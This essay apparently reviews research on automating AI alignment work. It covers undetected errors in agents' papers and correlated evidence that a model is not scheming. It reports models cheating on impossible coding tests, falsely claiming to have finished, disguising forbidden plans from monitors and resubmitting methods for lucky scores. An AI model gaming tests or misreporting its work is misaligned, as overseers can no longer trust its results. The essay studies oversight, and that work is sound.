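Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of agents' papers contain a human-like mistake and 2% contain an unfamiliar one. If reviewers catch 80% of the human-like mistakes but only 10% of the unfamiliar ones, they miss human-like mistakes in 2% of papers and unfamiliar ones in 1.8%. The unfamiliar mistakes nearly double the number reviewers miss, although they are only a sixth of all mistakes. If developers then train agents on the papers that passed review, unfamiliar mistakes may become more common, and that increase would be a failure created by training.

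The other three reasons don't describe new sources of error, so they are neither inherited nor created. They make it harder to find errors of any kind:

- **Correlated research.** As with majority votes among copies of one model, one agent's paper is a weak check on another's. Agents that train against the same reward model also learn to exploit the same flaws in it.
- **Volume.** A team with 400 hours for reviewing can spend 40 hours on each of ten papers, but only 24 minutes on each of a thousand. A laboratory that hired many more human researchers would have more papers to check too, but it would also have more people to check them.
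- **Arguments that people can't evaluate.** Making a superhuman system safe may require concepts that people don't have, or rules of thumb that an agent learned from vast amounts of data. Such an argument might be correct. But if people reward agents for arguments they can't follow, they are rewarding whatever sounds convincing, and any errors this encourages are created failures.

### Ten papers with one shared assumption

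Errors can also enter when people combine papers that are individually sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next model isn't scheming. All ten might rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, so if that theory is wrong, all ten could be wrong. Anyone who treats them as independent evidence will be too confident.

The size of the effect depends on the numbers, and the ones here are invented. Suppose that before anyone writes a paper, there is a 20% chance that the model is scheming. Each paper reports one test. A model that isn't scheming always passes, and a scheming model passes half the time if the paper's theory is right. If the theory is wrong, every model passes. Each theory has a 5% chance of being wrong.

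A scheming model therefore passes any one test with probability 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.525. If the ten papers rely on ten unrelated theories, it passes all the tests with probability

0.525¹⁰ ≈ 0.0016.

If they all rely on the same theory, the probability is

0.95 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.05 ≈ 0.051.

Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a model that has passed every test is scheming.

| Number of papers | Chance of scheming, if each paper has its own theory | Chance of scheming, if all share one theory |
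|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 11.6% | 11.6% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 1.3% |
| 20 | 0.00006% | 1.2% |

With ten papers, the shared theory makes the risk about 30 times as high as it would be with separate theories. Each paper is equally good in both cases, so reviewers who check the papers one at a time would find no difference. Adding ten more papers based on the same theory would barely reduce the risk, because they can't show that the theory is wrong.

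Human researchers share theories too, so the defence applies to part of this problem, but agents may share more of them than humans do. If five of the ten papers relied on one theory and five on another, unrelated one, the chance of scheming would fall to about 0.16%. Adding a second theory would therefore reduce the risk far more than adding ten more papers based on the same theory.

Asking an agent to pick out a few key papers would make the evidence easier to combine, but people would have to trust the agent's choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from forecasting and safety engineering, where analysts draw networks showing how pieces of evidence depend on each other. These methods can represent only the connections someone has thought of. Existing versions of debate also offer no satisfactory way to combine uncertain findings that may be wrong together.

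### Cheating on impossible tasks

Bowkis and colleagues cite two results as evidence that current models already make many errors. Both come from coding tasks that are impossible to complete without cheating. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples.

According to a table reproduced in the blog post *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, Opus 4.7 cheated 45% of the time by default and 12.5% of the time when the instructions discouraged cheating. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 also cheated 45% of the time by default, but the same instructions reduced their rates less, to 25% and 37.5%.

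*OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* attributes the GPT-5.5 figure to Apollo Research, an outside tester. The rate for the previous model, GPT-5.4, was 7%. The increase is good evidence that a newer model can be less honest about its failures than an older one.

Neither figure measures how often errors go undetected, because the testers knew that the tasks were impossible and that any claim of success was therefore false. In real research, there may be no one who knows whether a task is possible. To estimate how many false claims reviewers would miss, someone would have to show the claims to reviewers who didn't know whether the tasks were possible. The figures also lack a human comparison, so they can't show whether programmers under similar pressure would cheat less.

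Cheating can make an AI's abilities hard to measure even when people catch it. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports on an evaluation by METR, which estimated that the model could complete tasks that take humans either 11 hours or 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating. METR praised OpenAI for catching the cheating through internal monitoring. But every published example of cheating is one that somebody caught, so we can't tell from these examples how many others there were.

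### Agents compared with 28 researchers

The best evidence for automation comes from research whose results don't need a person's approval. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods to reduce ten known problems, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing methods, trying them on a small language model and reading each other's results.

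Three to five public tests measured each problem. The score on a test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved,

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score),

and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. A method that failed to improve even one test therefore scored zero overall. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly harmed the model's general abilities.

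The agents found methods that worked on all ten problems. In every case, the top method also improved on the untrained model in a test the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they usually reduced the problem in longer conversations run by an automated auditor. These checks make it much less likely that the agents had only learned to exploit the original tests. When agents worked on just one test for a problem, the improvement did not carry over.

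For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the problems, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Giving agents a human proposal as a starting point didn't improve their results.

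Chen and colleagues rightly don't treat this as a direct comparison between people and agents. The people never saw how their ideas performed, so they couldn't improve them, while the agents learned from every attempt. The lack of feedback made the scoring rule especially hard on people, because one overlooked test could reduce a good idea's score to zero. On three of the seven problems, no human proposal both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities.

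The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts, while people tried about four ideas per problem. If the scores of 150 equally good methods differed only by random noise, the best score would be too high by about 2.6 standard deviations of that noise on average. The study is strong evidence that agents can cheaply search for methods that work on a given test, but weak evidence that they have better ideas than people.

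It also provides some evidence that research by agents is correlated. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used the same basic approach, and on power-seeking, 95% did. The agents shared a literature survey and a forum for results, which may explain some of this agreement. Agents that use similar methods don't necessarily make the same mistakes, and there was no equivalent figure for a human team that shared its results.

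### What monitoring catches

Agents can work under closer supervision than most human researchers would accept. Each agent in the study had to describe its method before seeing any results, and the system locked that description so the agent couldn't invent a new rationale afterwards. One AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, another compared it with the description, and a third later read the agents' full records, including their written reasoning. These checks are a good reply to the claim that automation makes errors harder to find, at least for errors that appear in these records.

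The monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of the 39, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score. Others copied the format of a test or tried to disguise a forbidden plan. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three for its problem, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that was already effective.

The true rate of cheating could be higher, because Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and confirmed the suspected cheating, so the agents and their monitors may have shared blind spots. Chen and colleagues note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that the model was much less likely than earlier models to leave flawed code unreported. It also reports that the model tends to reason about how its work will be graded, although the effects on its behaviour appeared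 modest. That tendency would matter more if graders had to rely on their own judgement.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the trained model scored 65% on an automated safety audit, close to the released model's 72%. The automation plan depends on weaker models helping to align stronger ones in this way. But the agent had used the same kind of audit to choose its methods, so the score is weaker evidence about problems the audit doesn't cover. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures as a weakness, because agents can't optimise against a problem that nobody has learned to measure.

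### Two papers that experts rejected

Agents have done much worse on questions without a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect changes in the data given to a model. The agents had six days, $3,000 for model use and further money for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

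The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had managed the engineering, including hundreds of hours of computation, but dropped promising ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. In one paper, the agent tried a few signals inside a model, found they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

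This is a mistake on a fuzzy task, and a person caught it. The agents also gave up their more marketable claims when experiments failed to support them, rather than hiding the bad results, and Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. In five cases, a helper agent invented or misreported results, but the agent in charge noticed each time. So far, the agents' main problem on these questions has been poor research that experts could recognise, not persuasive research that fooled them.

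However, the reviewers had spent months on the same questions, and ordinary reviewers might not have done so well. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. This supports one part of the parity defence, since people are not very reliable judges of human research either.

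The study is limited because it covered only two papers, the reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and some of the researchers were publicly sceptical of rapid AI self-improvement. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems. Stronger models may do better, and the researchers plan to test some.

AI reviewers raised many of the same criticisms as the experts, and the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. We can't tell from two bad papers whether it would have recognised a good one. If it can recognise good papers, developers might train agents to satisfy it, which Kirgis and colleagues think could bring quick progress. But that training would also favour any errors the reviewer missed.

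### The comparison that nobody has made

In these studies, a program could check whether a score had improved, and an agent's account of its experiments could be checked against the code and logs. Some of the scores relied on AI graders, but none required a person to find the research convincing. Experts had to judge whether the experiments answered the original question. It is harder still to determine whether a method would keep a much more powerful model safe, because neither a test on today's models nor an expert's approval can establish that.

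None of the studies compares how many wrong conclusions reviewers accept from agents and from people. Agents could be wrong less often than people and still have more errors go undetected, as in the earlier best-of-100 example.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest two sources of test questions with known answers: research that people completed after the agents' training data ends, and work that experts can judge reliably but non-experts can't. Researchers could give the same questions to people and agents, then have the same reviewers judge the answers without knowing who wrote them. To test the effect of optimisation pressure, they could train the agents on those reviewers' verdicts and repeat the comparison with new questions. If the reviewers missed more of the agents' errors than of the people's only after this training, the training would have created the failure. If they already did so before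 the training, a likely explanation would be that the agents' mistakes were unfamiliar to them.
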